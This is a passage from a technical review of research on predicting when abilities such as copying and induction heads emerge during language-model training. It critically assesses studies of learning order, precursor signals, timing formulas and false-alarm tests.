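An observer who measures *c* before the switch sees a network in the pooling valley, which need not change much as the other valley sinks. The variance of fluctuations around the bottom of a valley is inversely proportional to its curvature, so flatter valleys have larger fluctuations. For the second-order curve used earlier, *rm*² + *m*⁴, the curvature at *m* = 0 is 2*r*, which falls to zero at the transition. As *r* goes from 0.5 to 0.01, the variance grows fiftyfold. The earlier first-order curve, *rm*² − 2*m*⁴ + *m*⁶, has the same curvature at *m*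 = 0, but its transition comes at *r* = 1, when the valley is still steep. As *r* goes from 1.5 to 1, the variance grows by only half.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that the leap has no precursor signal and that the onset of copying is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". They contrast this with linear attention, where growing fluctuations could signal pooling in advance and copying develops gradually enough to track. On their view, evaluators need to know which kind of transition an ability goes through before deciding how to monitor it.

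The conclusion in the appendix is more cautious: there need not be a smooth precursor in the order parameter itself. The argument supports this version better, because the second valley exists before the leap and a measurement other than *c* might detect it. For example, an evaluator could impose the copying pattern on a network that is still pooling and see whether its answers improve, much as Baherwani and colleagues did with attention weights from a later checkpoint. The evaluator would have to know the pattern already, but would not need a later checkpoint.

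The theory also predicts where the leap will happen, so the leap is "unpredictable" only from observation. For long sequences, the number of examples required grows roughly as *L* × (ln *L*)², where *L* is the sequence length, so going from 25 to 50 tokens should roughly triple it. Trained networks matched the predicted boundary across a range of sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes. As with the percolation formula, a forecaster could know the threshold in advance without any warning from the run.

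### From equilibrium to a training run

The theory describes where a network should end up with a given amount of data, and it has no variable for the training step. In the experiments, each number of sequences had its own network, which trained repeatedly on a fixed set. The leap in *c* at about 300 sequences is therefore a difference between finished networks, and it doesn't show that *c* would leap during a single run. A language model sees new text at every step, so it never settles into the end state for any one amount of data.

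Lavie and colleagues tested the theory with Adam, a standard training method, and with a noisy method designed to sample from the Bayesian distribution. For softmax attention, the results from both methods closely matched the predictions. But the noisy runs started from networks that Adam had produced, so they were not a fully independent check. For linear attention, some of the ten Adam runs at each data size got stuck in a worse solution. The researchers excluded these runs from the comparison based on loss alone, without looking at the order parameters.

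None of the runs with softmax attention got stuck. This helps the theory's predictions but complicates the case against early warning. If the pooling valley trapped networks during training, some should have stayed there after the copying valley became deeper, so the networks must have had a way across. Training changes the individual weights, and the researchers note that, for linear attention, its path does not follow the slope of the reduced curve. There could be signals along that path that a network is moving toward copying, and an equilibrium theory can't rule them out.

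The mathematics also assumes a very wide network, and the task supplies the correct output at every position instead of requiring the model to predict the next token in ordinary text. Lavie and colleagues name a two-layer transformer as the natural next step, since a second layer might change the kind of transition. A second layer would also matter for forecasting, because the ability that appears suddenly in their theory is the precursor to induction. Even if the previous-token head forms without warning, its appearance can still be an early sign of the induction head that depends on it. Howe's forecasts, which use the previous-token head in this way, are a possible counterexample to the broader claim that such jumps can't be anticipated.

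## Do language models learn related tasks in the same order?

A structure test can warn about future runs only if the structure behind a group of tasks exists in real language models and recurs across runs. Proponents of the first view expect this, but the results on random seeds give some reason to doubt it. The most direct evidence comes from comparing the order in which different models learn a fixed list of tasks. A common order would suggest that the models build on the same structure, but it would not show when a new model will learn any of the tasks.

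### A suite of tasks with known parts

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis, the idea that models learn skills in a stable order, with the parts of a skill before the whole, and that different models share this order. They wrote 53 simple tasks and built 38 composite tasks by chaining simple operations.

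| Type | Task | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Copying | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| Simple | Verb to gerund | run | running |
| Simple | Country to capital | Afghanistan | Kabul |
| Simple | Two-step arithmetic | 3 + 4, then multiply by 2 | 14 |
| Composite | Gerund, then uppercase | run | RUNNING |
| Composite | Spanish to English, then reverse | hola | olleh |
| Composite | Lowercase, then first letter | AFGHANISTAN | a |

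The model gets credit only for exactly the right answer. The researchers chained the operations themselves, so they know what each composite task contains, but they do not claim that a model carries out the operations separately. Tasks that share an operation are natural candidates for a structure test. For example, 13 of the 38 composite tasks involve uppercasing, so a model that learns to uppercase might soon improve on many of them.

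Liu and colleagues studied nine public models from four families: OLMo-2 (1, 7 and 13 billion parameters), OLMo-3 (7 billion), Pythia (410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion) and LLM360 (Crystal and Amber, 7 billion each). Crystal was trained on much more code than Amber, which was trained mainly on natural language. In the main analysis, they counted a task as having emerged when a model's accuracy reached 80%.

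The emergence times are coarse. The researchers report checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart, although twenty checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. Either spacing is too wide to date the jump in copying or to tell a sudden gain from a gradual one. Some of the tests are also very short, which adds noise. Basic arithmetic has ten questions, and a model with a true accuracy of 70% would score at least 80% on it about 38% of the time.

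### How closely the orders agree

Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by emergence time in each model and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings for each pair of models. A correlation of 1 means that the orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 across 45 pairs, with a mean of 0.81. (The 45 pairs come from ten models, the nine in the text plus a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model included in the results.) On a list of 100 tasks without ties, a correlation of 0.81 means that a task's position typically differs by about 18 places between the two models, compared with about 41 places for random orders.

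The models first learned copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to. They then learned to change letters to upper or lower case, followed by word forms such as plurals, then translation, and finally a long tail of harder tasks. Amber and Crystal learned tasks in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.87, despite their different training data. Models of similar size often agreed more closely than models of the same family. The correlation was 0.92 between OLMo-2 1B and Pythia 1.4B, but only 0.72 between OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-2 13B.

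The agreement depends heavily on how one defines emergence. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison for 36 pairs of models with other thresholds, including relative ones, which use a fraction of each model's own best score:

| A task has emerged when accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
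| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The researchers attribute the collapse to weak models. A model whose best score on a task is 10% reaches half of that score at 5%, when it still can't do the task in any useful sense. They suggest that a fixed threshold marks the point at which the computation starts to work.

Tasks that a model never learns may also contribute to the collapse. Liu and colleagues rank all of these as tied for last. Suppose that two models learn the same 50 tasks out of 100, in unrelated orders, and never learn the other 50. Their correlation would still be 0.86, because they agree on which tasks come last. Under a relative threshold, a task counts as learned even if the model's best score on it is very low, so most of this agreement disappears. Ties don't explain all of the agreement that Liu and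 colleagues found, since their plot of emergence times also shows a common order among the tasks that most models learn. But a correlation limited to tasks that both models learned would be better evidence of a shared order, and they do not report one.

Each model in the comparison was also trained only once, so the correlations reflect the combined effects of size, data and chance. They can't show how much the order would vary between two runs of the same model with different random seeds.

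### Whether the parts come before the whole

Models could learn tasks in the same order simply because some tasks are easier than others. Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that a composite task emerges after its parts. They report this order in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite task emerged before one of its parts, and in 3 cases before both. They do not explain how 38 composite tasks give 76 cases. If the order were random, with two parts per task and no ties, each outcome would occur in about 25 cases.

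The result clearly differs from chance, but it is weaker evidence of dependence than it looks. A composite task that emerges at the same checkpoint as its parts counts as in order, which could happen often because the checkpoints are so far apart. Composite tasks are also harder in general, so they might emerge later even if the model learned them separately. For example, producing "RUNNING" from "run" leaves more room for error than producing "running". A useful control would check whether composite tasks also emerge after simple tasks that they don't contain.

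All three cases in which the composite task came before both parts involve finding a first letter. The simple version of this task uses a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite versions use a single word, so the simple version may be harder. Some composite tasks also have shortcuts. A model asked to translate "hello" into Spanish and give the first letter can answer "h" without knowing "hola". A structure test for real abilities would have the same problem, because the model may learn a different dependence from the one the test's designer has in mind.

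Even if models reliably learned the parts of a task before the whole, we couldn't predict from that order how long the delay between them would be. For example, thirteen tasks that need uppercasing might emerge one by one over hundreds of billions of tokens after the model has learned to uppercase, and the order would still be correct.

### Estimating a learning curve from other tasks

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the whole learning curve of a composite task from its function vector, a list of numbers that represents the task inside the model. To compute this vector, they gave the model prompts for the task, recorded its internal state at the last position before the answer, and averaged these states over the prompts it answered correctly. They used the full state after one layer for eight of the nine models, and the output of selected attention heads in a single layer for OLMo-2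 13B.

They measured how similar two tasks are by the distance between their vectors, scaled to length 1:

similarity(*i*, *j*) = exp(−‖*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

This equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that the constant σ controls. The researchers then held out one composite task at a time and estimated its accuracy at each step by kernel ridge regression, a standard method that estimates an unknown value from similar known cases. Their formula can be rearranged as

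estimated accuracy at step *t* = the sum of *w*ⱼ × *a*ⱼ(*t*) over all the other tasks *j*,

where *a*ⱼ(*t*) is the model's accuracy on task *j* at step *t*. The weights *w*ⱼ depend only on the vectors and two fixed constants, so they are the same at every step. Suppose that the weights for producing uppercase gerunds are 0.5 for uppercase plurals, 0.3 for ordinary gerunds and 0.2 for uppercasing. If the model scores 80%, 90% and 60% on those tasks at some checkpoint, the estimate for uppercase gerunds is 79%.

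Across models, the mean *R*² over 26 held-out tasks ranged from about 0.68 to 0.84, and the average error in accuracy ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers used only simple tasks to make the estimates, the error rose for every model, to between 19 and 32 points. They conclude that composite tasks share something that their parts do not capture. Lubana and colleagues suspected something similar about unscrambling in their invented language.

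*R*² here is the square of the ordinary correlation between the estimated and actual curves, so it ignores differences in height. If the actual scores are 0, 20, 40 and 80% and the estimates are 0, 10, 20 and 40%, *R*² is 1, although the average error is 17.5 points. OLMo-2 13B could therefore have a slightly higher *R*² with simple tasks alone (0.86 instead of 0.84) even though its error more than doubled. Any two curves that rise during training will also correlate to some extent, even if the tasks are unrelated, so the plain average of the other tasks' curves would have been a useful baseline.

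Some held-out tasks were very similar to others in the suite. The paper's best example is translating French into English uppercase, with an *R*² of 0.99, but the suite also includes the same task for Spanish. Estimates for translating English into French uppercase were much less accurate, with an *R*² of 0.51. The researchers left out tasks whose scores barely changed during training, mostly those that involve reversing a word. This is reasonable for measuring a correlation, but abilities that never appear are the ones needed to check for false alarms.

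### Reconstruction or forecast

Liu and colleagues write that they can predict the curves of composite tasks "without ever evaluating them during training". Their regression uses none of the held-out task's scores, but it does use that task's function vector, and obtaining the vector requires running the task and checking the answers. The paper doesn't name the checkpoint that supplied the vectors. The model must already have been able to answer some of the prompts at that checkpoint, because the vectors are averaged over correct answers.

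The estimate for step *t* also requires the other tasks' scores at step *t*. The researchers smoothed the curves too, which mixes each score with those from neighbouring checkpoints, including later ones. The method therefore reconstructs a learning curve from other curves in the same run rather than forecasting it. Its success is evidence that tasks with similar internal representations improve at similar times, as expected if the tasks share structure.

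A forecaster could come closer to a real prediction by applying the weights from a finished model to a new run. This would estimate the new model's current ability on an untested task, which could be useful when testing is expensive or dangerous. Warning of a future jump would require something more, such as a way to predict the other tasks' scores.

### Grammar before other abilities

Syntax is a natural case in which one structure comes before several abilities. In the BERT experiments by Chen and colleagues, the attention structure formed before the jump in BLiMP accuracy and at about the same time as an abrupt improvement on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the GLUE tasks before testing it. They found similar curves in an independent set of BERT runs.

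Their interventions show how far the later abilities depended on the structure. The table gives average scores after 100,000 steps:

| Training | BLiMP (grammar) | GLUE (language understanding) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74% | 74% |
| Penalty on grammatical attention throughout | 67% | 69% |
| Reward for grammatical attention throughout | 74% | 59% |

Guessing would give 50% on BLiMP, so the models with the penalty still learned a good deal of grammar. Chen and colleagues note that a model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what the attention structure normally provides. A test for this structure would have missed the grammar these models learned. The reward did not improve the final grammar score and lowered the GLUE score by 15 points.

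The attention structure can also fail to form. With the penalty in place, the models began to learn a competing strategy at about 6,000 steps. If the researchers removed the penalty before then, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual. If they waited much longer, the sharp rise never came. An event that occurs in every normal run may therefore not occur if a developer changes early training.

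More recent work has looked for a similar order in models that, unlike BERT, predict the next token. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports the same order in every training run it examined. Before step 100, the models learned which verbs take an object. They learned distinctions between classes of verbs after step 100 and relative clauses after step 1,000. This fits the idea that complex structures build on simpler ones, but the paper cautions that the order could also come from how often each construction appears in the training data.

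How often a construction appears seems to affect when models learn it. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) compares embedded questions, such as "I know what she bought", with pseudo-clefts, such as "What she bought was a book". In both, the model has to connect "what" to the missing object of "bought". Embedded questions are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts in a collection of annotated English web text. The mechanism for embedded questions was close to its final strength by step 4,000, while the mechanism for pseudo-clefts was still below its final strength at step 10,000. Two abilities can rely on similar computations and still develop at different times, so a structure test that uses only common sentences might give a warning far too early for rare ones.

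If frequency explains the order, a shared order is weaker evidence of shared structure. Most English training sets contain roughly the same mix of common and rare constructions, so models would learn them in a similar order even if no skill depended on any other. An order set by frequency could also change with the training data. Amber and Crystal learned in closely matching orders, which is some evidence that the order holds across datasets, but both models learned from large amounts of English.

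An early model might also pass a grammar test by choosing the right verb form after familiar words, without having learned the general rule. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that features inside early Pythia checkpoints, from 1 to 4 billion tokens, responded mainly to particular tokens and irregular word forms. Features for broader grammatical categories developed later. A model may also pass a grammar test before it learns what constructions mean. *CxMP* (2026), which tests whether models understand the meaning that a construction adds to a sentence, found that OLMo-2 7B and 13B learned to judge grammatical acceptability relatively early but took much longer to learn these meanings.

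### Shared phases with different dates

The broadest evidence for a common path through training concerns ordinary next-word prediction. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared models' predictions with those of very simple rules. One rule uses only how common a word is. Others, called *n*-gram rules, use how often a word follows the preceding one to four words. They also measured how close a word's meaning is to that of the words before it.

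The researchers examined 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including the extra Pythia runs by van der Wal and colleagues. Every model went through three phases. In the first, its predictions came to reflect how common each word is. In the second, the influence of word frequency fell while that of five-word sequences rose sharply. In the third, the changes slowed down. Word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity of meaning together explained 86 to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that a model gave to words at the peak of the first phase, and at least half of it from then on.

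Two other types of model, Mamba and RWKV, went through the same phases as transformers. Michaelov and colleagues trained small models of both types on the same text, in the same order, as a transformer. From step 80 on, the probabilities from any two of these models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when the models differed in both type and seed. The Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and saw only about 2 billion tokens, so it is less certain that larger ones would behave the same way.

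The timing of the phases varied much more. Larger Pythia models generally entered them earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 sizes entered them later than the smaller. Models trained on the OpenWebText dataset generally needed fewer steps than the Pythia models, even though each of their steps contained only a quarter as many tokens. The phases therefore don't begin at the same number of steps or tokens in all of the models.

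The rank correlations in the task suite also measure only the order in which tasks are learned, not the time between them. Suppose a model learns tasks A, B and C at 10, 20 and 40 billion tokens in one run, and at 50, 300 and 310 billion in another. The rank correlation is 1. But after seeing A in the second run, a forecaster who relied on the first would expect B 10 billion tokens later, and it would take 250 billion. Scaling the times in proportion would help only a little, since it would predict B at 100 billion tokens instead of 300 billion.

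The phases are also too general to be a structure test for a particular ability. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that models begin to do well on benchmarks only after passing through the stages where they rely on simple word statistics, and the larger Pythia models started to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks during the third phase. But every model they tested reached that phase, including small ones that never acquire many of the abilities larger models have.

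### Steps and slopes

Even within a single run, related properties can develop in different ways. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied OLMo-2 1B at 37 checkpoints, one every thousand steps up to step 36,000. At each checkpoint, four probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to detect a property from a model's internal states, had to distinguish pairs of sentences. The onset in the table is the first checkpoint at which a probe's accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reached 70%. The last column shows how well a classifier did from the words alone.

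| What the probe distinguishes | Example | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral meaning in context | lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" someone | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Syntax | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

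Accuracy on the first two jumped from near chance to near its final level between neighbouring checkpoints. On the other two it rose gradually, over about 3,000 to 5,000 training steps. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that a model quickly learns what it can from individual words, and more slowly learns what requires combining several words. If this were true in general, abilities that combine several skills would be easier to track as they develop than the skills themselves. But the evidence is four probes on one training run, and the checkpoints were a thousand training steps apart, so even the apparent jumps could have been rapid but gradual increases.

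The order of the onsets exactly follows the last column, so it may reflect how easily the answer can be predicted from individual words. Reblitz-Richardson therefore used a stricter test for moral meaning in context, training the probe on three kinds of sentence pair and testing it on a fourth that shared almost none of their key words. Accuracy rose from 55% at the start to 67% at step 2,000 and 78% at step 5,000, and levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000. The gradual rise is therefore probably real, but on the stricter test accuracy passed 70% by step 3,000 instead of step 5,000.

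Syntax came last here, whereas the other studies found that models learn much of it early. The probes averaged the model's internal states over each sentence, which makes two sentences with the same words in a different order hard to tell apart, and this may explain the difference. The order in which a model appears to learn tasks can therefore depend on how learning is measured as well as on the model.

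The dates are even more sensitive. For moral meaning in context, Reblitz-Richardson repeated the measurement on the same model and training run, using four random divisions of the sentence pairs into training and test sets. The onset came at step 4,000 for two divisions and at step 7,000 for the other two, a difference of about 6 billion training tokens.

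## Can the time of a jump be predicted in a new run?

A forecaster who knows the order in which a model will learn a set of tasks still doesn't know when it will learn the next one. Three papers try to predict when a model will learn induction. Aoyama and colleagues calculate the time from the training settings before the run starts. Howe and Dong (2026, *The Kinetics of Training*) wait for the previous-token head to form and then estimate how much longer induction will take. A natural baseline is to predict the same step for every model, since a method that does no better than this adds nothing.

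### A date from batch size and context length

Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, with batches of 4 to 512 sequences and context lengths of 4 to 2,048 tokens. They approximated each model's prefix-matching curve by three straight lines and took the first bend, where the score begins to climb, as the emergence time. They left out three models whose contexts were too short for induction heads to form and added six Pythia models, which gave them 35 data points. The formula that fitted these best was

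*U* = e^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62),

where *U* is the number of steps, *B* the batch size and *C* the context length. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by 23%, and doubling the context length cuts it by 35%. Model size made no significant difference.

For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, e^13.26 is about 574,000, 16^0.37 is 2.79 and 1,024^0.62 is 73.5. The predicted step is therefore 574,000 / (2.79 × 73.5), or about 2,800. The researchers trained three seeds with these settings, and induction heads emerged at about step 3,200 on average. They did the same for five other configurations:

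| Batch size | Context length | Step from the formula | Average observed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The formula captures the large differences, but it is off by more than 30% in two of the six cases, even though the fit included one run of each configuration. Chance explains only part of this error, because runs with the same settings but different seeds typically differed by 2 to 16%. The gaps between checkpoints, which were about 600 steps around the jump in the worked example, also contribute.

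Some of the error looks systematic. When the context length doubled from 1,024 to 2,048, the observed time fell by about 11% instead of the predicted 35%. When the batch size quadrupled from 128 to 512, it fell by 16% instead of 40%. Aoyama and colleagues note that increasing the batch size beyond 128 makes little further difference. They also suspect that very long contexts can delay induction, because the model has to find the earlier token among more candidates. This matters for large models, which usually train with big batches and long contexts.

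The correlation between predicted and observed times is 0.986 when both are measured in tokens rather than steps. Converting steps to tokens multiplies both the prediction and the observation by batch size times context length. That product varies greatly between configurations, so the conversion alone raises the correlation. A stricter test used 28 of the models to predict the number of steps for the other seven, and did this for five different groups of seven. The formula explained 77 to 93% of the variation in steps.

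The formula fits other measurements less well. For Pythia's settings, it predicts a jump at about step 400, or 0.8 billion tokens, but Howe found almost no sign of induction in Pythia models after 1.07 billion tokens. The error is larger for the first generation of OLMo, which Aoyama and colleagues had excluded because they assumed its jump came before the first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens. OLMo uses about 4 million tokens per step, so the formula predicts a jump at roughly 300 steps, or a little over 1 billion tokens. Howe found that repetition still lowered the model's loss by only 0.71 nats at 8 billion tokens, and that the benefit passed 2 nats by 12 billion. A threshold of 2 nats marks a later point than the first bend in a curve, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

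The learning rate may be part of the explanation. It doesn't appear in the formula, and Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak rate for all the models they trained. In Howe's experiments, changing the learning rate altered the timing considerably.

A more accurate version of the formula would help in planning a run, for example in deciding when to save checkpoints most often. But the formula predicts the same jump time for every seed, so it can't show whether a particular run is early or late.

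### A fixed ratio between precursor and capability

Dong predicts that induction will emerge at a fixed multiple of the time the previous-token head took to form. In five Pythia models, Dong dated each event to the step when the best head's score first passed 0.5 and fitted a ratio of 1.241. If the previous-token head passes the threshold at step 600, the forecast for induction is 600 × 1.241, or about step 745.

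Dong then fixed the ratio and applied it to six other Pythia models. All six predictions were within 25% of the measured step, with a median error of 5%. Five of the six models differed little from those used to derive the ratio, because they were trained on the same collection of text with duplicates removed. The median error ranged from 4.4% to 13% across six variants of the analysis, depending on the threshold and the method of interpolation.

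For comparison, Dong made the same kind of prediction from 200 randomly chosen heads, with an error of 42.5%. Predicting the same step for every model would have been a harder baseline to beat, because all Pythia models share the same batch size and context length. In the five that Howe examined, induction was almost absent at step 512 and strong at step 1,000, with no public checkpoint in between. Guessing step 716 for all five, without looking at any model, would give an error of at most 40%.

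A constant date would probably do much better than that, because Dong interpolates each event's date between checkpoints, so the date depends only on the scores at steps 512 and 1,000. If the induction score is 0.02 at step 512 in every model and between 0.7 and 0.95 at step 1,000, the interpolated dates run from about step 720 to step 820, and a constant date of 770 is within 7% of them all. The median error of 5% may therefore be no improvement on a constant date.

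Interpolating between checkpoints also removes any advance warning. If induction passes the threshold after about step 710, as it must in models with scores like these, a ratio of 1.241 puts the previous-token head after about step 570. Both events then fall between the same two checkpoints, so a forecaster can't date the previous-token head until the checkpoint at step 1,000, when the model already has the ability.

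Dong also tested a version that predicts the jump in advance, using a single attention score from step 512, when none of the models had yet acquired induction. All six predictions were again within 25%, with a median error of 12.8%. However, predicting the same time for every one of these models might well have been more accurate.

OLMo-1B provides the best evidence that the ratio describes something general. Its architecture, tokenizer and training data differ from Pythia's, and its jump comes several times later, so a constant date taken from Pythia would be badly wrong. Dong measured a ratio of 1.244, almost the same as in Pythia. However, this is only one model, and the close match is partly luck. In Howe's measurements of OLMo, the previous-token score was 0.43 at 8 billion tokens, just under Dong's threshold, and induction was present by 12 billion. Both events therefore probably fell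 within that interval, where the ratio cannot exceed 1.5.

### The theory behind the ratio

Dong derives the ratio from a theory in which a capability needs several parts of the network to fall into place together, with no benefit from having only some of them. If each extra part multiplies the expected wait by the same factor e^β, then

time for a capability with *K* parts / time for one part = e^(β(*K* − 1)).

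Induction has two parts, so a ratio of 1.241 means that β is 0.216. For a mechanism with four parts, the same β gives a ratio of e^(3 × 0.216), or 1.9. Dong counted four parts in the mechanism that identifies the right person in a sentence, and measured a ratio of 2.1. The two values match reasonably well, but Dong compared them after the fact and does not count the match as a prediction.

There is good evidence that all the parts are necessary. Dong tested seven capabilities in Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, removing one necessary attention head at a time. In the 32 cases with at least two necessary heads, removing one of them left a median of 17% of the capability, while removing a random head left it intact.

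The assumption about timing is more doubtful. In the theory, a capability has the same chance of forming at every moment, however long the wait has been, as in radioactive decay. About one wait in ten would then be under a tenth of the average, and about one in seven would be over twice the average. In Howe's runs, though, the slowest seed took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. Dong reports that successive stages within a run tend to be fast or slow together, which would make their ratio steadier than the times themselves. But if the last stage had the same chance of finishing at every moment, the time of the precursor could not predict when it finished to within a few percent, so the ratio may hold for a different reason.

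The delay is also much less regular for an ability that builds on induction. Dong tested whether models could learn an arbitrary labelling from a few examples in the prompt. Models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters acquired this ability at around step 3,900, after about five times as many steps as induction took. The 160-million-parameter model took until about step 12,400. The 70-million-parameter model acquired induction but never acquired this ability in 143,000 steps. Using induction to predict the ability would therefore have given a false alarm for the 70-million-parameter model and a misleading date for the 160-million-parameter model.

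### Forecasts for individual seeds

Howe's thirty runs of one configuration can be used to test whether a prediction contains information about the individual run, since predicting the same date for every run can't distinguish between them. The models were two-layer transformers that learned an artificial language in which the probabilities for the next token depend on the current one, and passages recur at varying distances. The distances have to vary because a model could otherwise copy from a fixed number of positions back, a shortcut that Howe discovered in an early design.

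The alarm goes off when a first-layer head's previous-token score reaches 0.10. Induction counts as present once repetition lowers the loss by at least 2 nats in two consecutive tests. The alarm came before induction in all thirty runs, by 825 to 1,125 steps. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to the jump. The rank correlation between alarm and jump was 0.977, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.995. The best loss threshold ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps.

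Howe then used the alarm to forecast the step at which the jump would occur. The forecast is an interval centered 975 steps after the alarm, with its width set by the errors on fifteen of the runs. The interval was 300 steps wide and contained the jump in all of the other fifteen runs. For example, an alarm at step 5,500 gives a forecast of steps 6,325 to 6,625.

Without the alarm, an interval covering all thirty jumps would have to be 1,750 steps wide. The precursor therefore reduces the uncertainty by a factor of almost six, which no fixed date or formula based on settings can do. But the variation it explains is modest. Howe had decided in advance that the test would be meaningful only if the slowest run took at least 1.3 times as long as the fastest, and the actual ratio was 1.31.

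### Blind tests and the 1.19 multiplier

Howe recorded the rule publicly before training any new models, then scored it once on each new set of runs. The first set had wider networks and less repetition in the data. The second had the original architecture and a new language with different statistics. The third had a new learning rate, and Howe tested a revised rule on it.

| What changed | Forecast interval after an alarm at step *t* | Jumps inside the interval |
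|---|---|---|
| Network width and amount of repetition | *t* + 825 to *t* + 1,125 | 10 of 10 |
| Language | *t* + 825 to *t* + 1,125 | 9 of 10 |
| Learning rate | 1.11*t* to 1.36*t* | 5 of 5 |

The fixed delay of 975 steps had worked in the first two blind tests because the settings changed in those tests happened to leave the overall pace of learning about the same. The revision was necessary because other changes lengthened the delay. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between precursor and induction grew by a factor of 2.27, and halving the batch size increased it by a factor of 2.35.

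Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the gap between the alarm and the jump was a roughly constant share of the total time to the jump. The alarm typically came 84.3% of the way to the jump, and between 74% and 90% of the way in every run. The jump therefore typically comes at about 1.19 times the time of the alarm (1 / 0.843). Howe has no established explanation for this figure.

The new rule works across more configurations, but its interval is less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, the interval runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480. This span of 1,375 steps is not much less than the whole spread of the original thirty runs, so five successes are weak evidence. However, the ratio in the five new runs was between 1.16 and 1.23, within about 3% of the central estimate, which is closer than the interval required.

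Howe's ratio and Dong's 1.241 measure different things, although they look like the same constant. Howe uses a threshold of 0.10 for the precursor and a gain in nats for the capability, while Dong uses a score of 0.5 for both. Other thresholds would give other ratios. Both find that the delay grows in proportion to the time already taken, which is more useful to a forecaster than either ratio.

### Runs in which induction cannot form

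Howe tested for false alarms on fifteen blocked runs, in which induction could not form. Ten used the same artificial language without any repetition, and five used models with only one layer. None of the fifteen set off the alarm.

This surprised Howe, who had expected the previous-token head to form in models trained on data without repetition as well. Its score in those models stayed between 0.036 and 0.061, below the threshold of 0.10. In that language, a model needs only the current token to predict the next one unless a passage repeats, so a model trained without repetition gains nothing by attending to the previous token. There were no false alarms because the language had this feature.

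Howe therefore designed a language in which the precursor is useful even without induction. The next token depends on the current token and on one bit of information from the token before it. Ten models learned this language under conditions that prevented induction, and an alarm based on the precursor alone went off falsely in all ten, at steps ranging from 650 to 4,400. Ordinary text resembles this language more than the simpler one, because the last two words usually predict the next word better than the last word alone.

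Howe fixed this by requiring a second signal at the same time, a small benefit from repetition in the model's predictions, well below the level that counts as induction. The second signal was also unreliable alone, giving short-lived false alarms in two of ten runs. Together, the two signals gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs of either language. In ten runs of the harder language where induction did form, they ranked the jumps in the correct order and appeared a median of 1,900 steps ahead. Howe had specified the combination before seeing these results.

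Across all the experiments, the appropriate version of the alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. If these runs are representative, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 9%. For the ten blocked runs in the harder language alone, the data are compatible with a rate as high as 26%.

Dong's experiments show another way the precursor can mislead. Dong trained Pythia models with 70 million parameters on ordinary text, in small batches that did not produce induction, and then switched to a mixture rich in repeated passages. When the switch was immediate, induction formed after about 500 steps. After 600 steps of ordinary text, it took about 1,100. After 3,600 steps, it did not form in the next 4,400. The previous-token head kept getting stronger throughout the wait, so an alarm based on it would have signaled a coming ability that the model could no longer learn from that mixture.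 Validation loss (loss on text held back from training) also fell smoothly, from 5.46 to 1.63.

The problem was apparently a shortage of free attention heads. The heads' attention patterns became more fixed as the wait went on. Dong restored the ability to learn induction in all six models tested by resetting only the weights that determine where the heads attend, but in none by resetting the weights that determine what they copy. A forecaster may therefore need to measure both whether the first part of the mechanism has formed and whether the network still has room for the rest.

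### Early behaviour and timing

Before each jump in Howe's thirty runs, the models showed a slight, growing benefit from repetition. Runs in which this benefit rose earlier did not tend to jump earlier. The rank correlation between this early behaviour and the time of the jump was −0.03.

This is a reason for caution about structure tests that use only a model's output, such as those of Lubana and colleagues, because a test can detect real progress before a jump without helping to predict when the jump will happen. It is also a problem for finer scores, which rely on detecting partial success at the task itself.

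The result doesn't rule out behavioural tests in general. Howe measured an early form of the target ability, whereas a structure test should measure something that comes before that ability. For induction, the closest behavioural equivalent would be a test that a model can pass only by using the token before the current one, which Howe's experiments do not include. The thirty runs also jumped at similar times, which left little variation for a noisy score to predict. Early behaviour might distinguish configurations with very different jump times, even if it can't rank seeds by jump time within one configuration.

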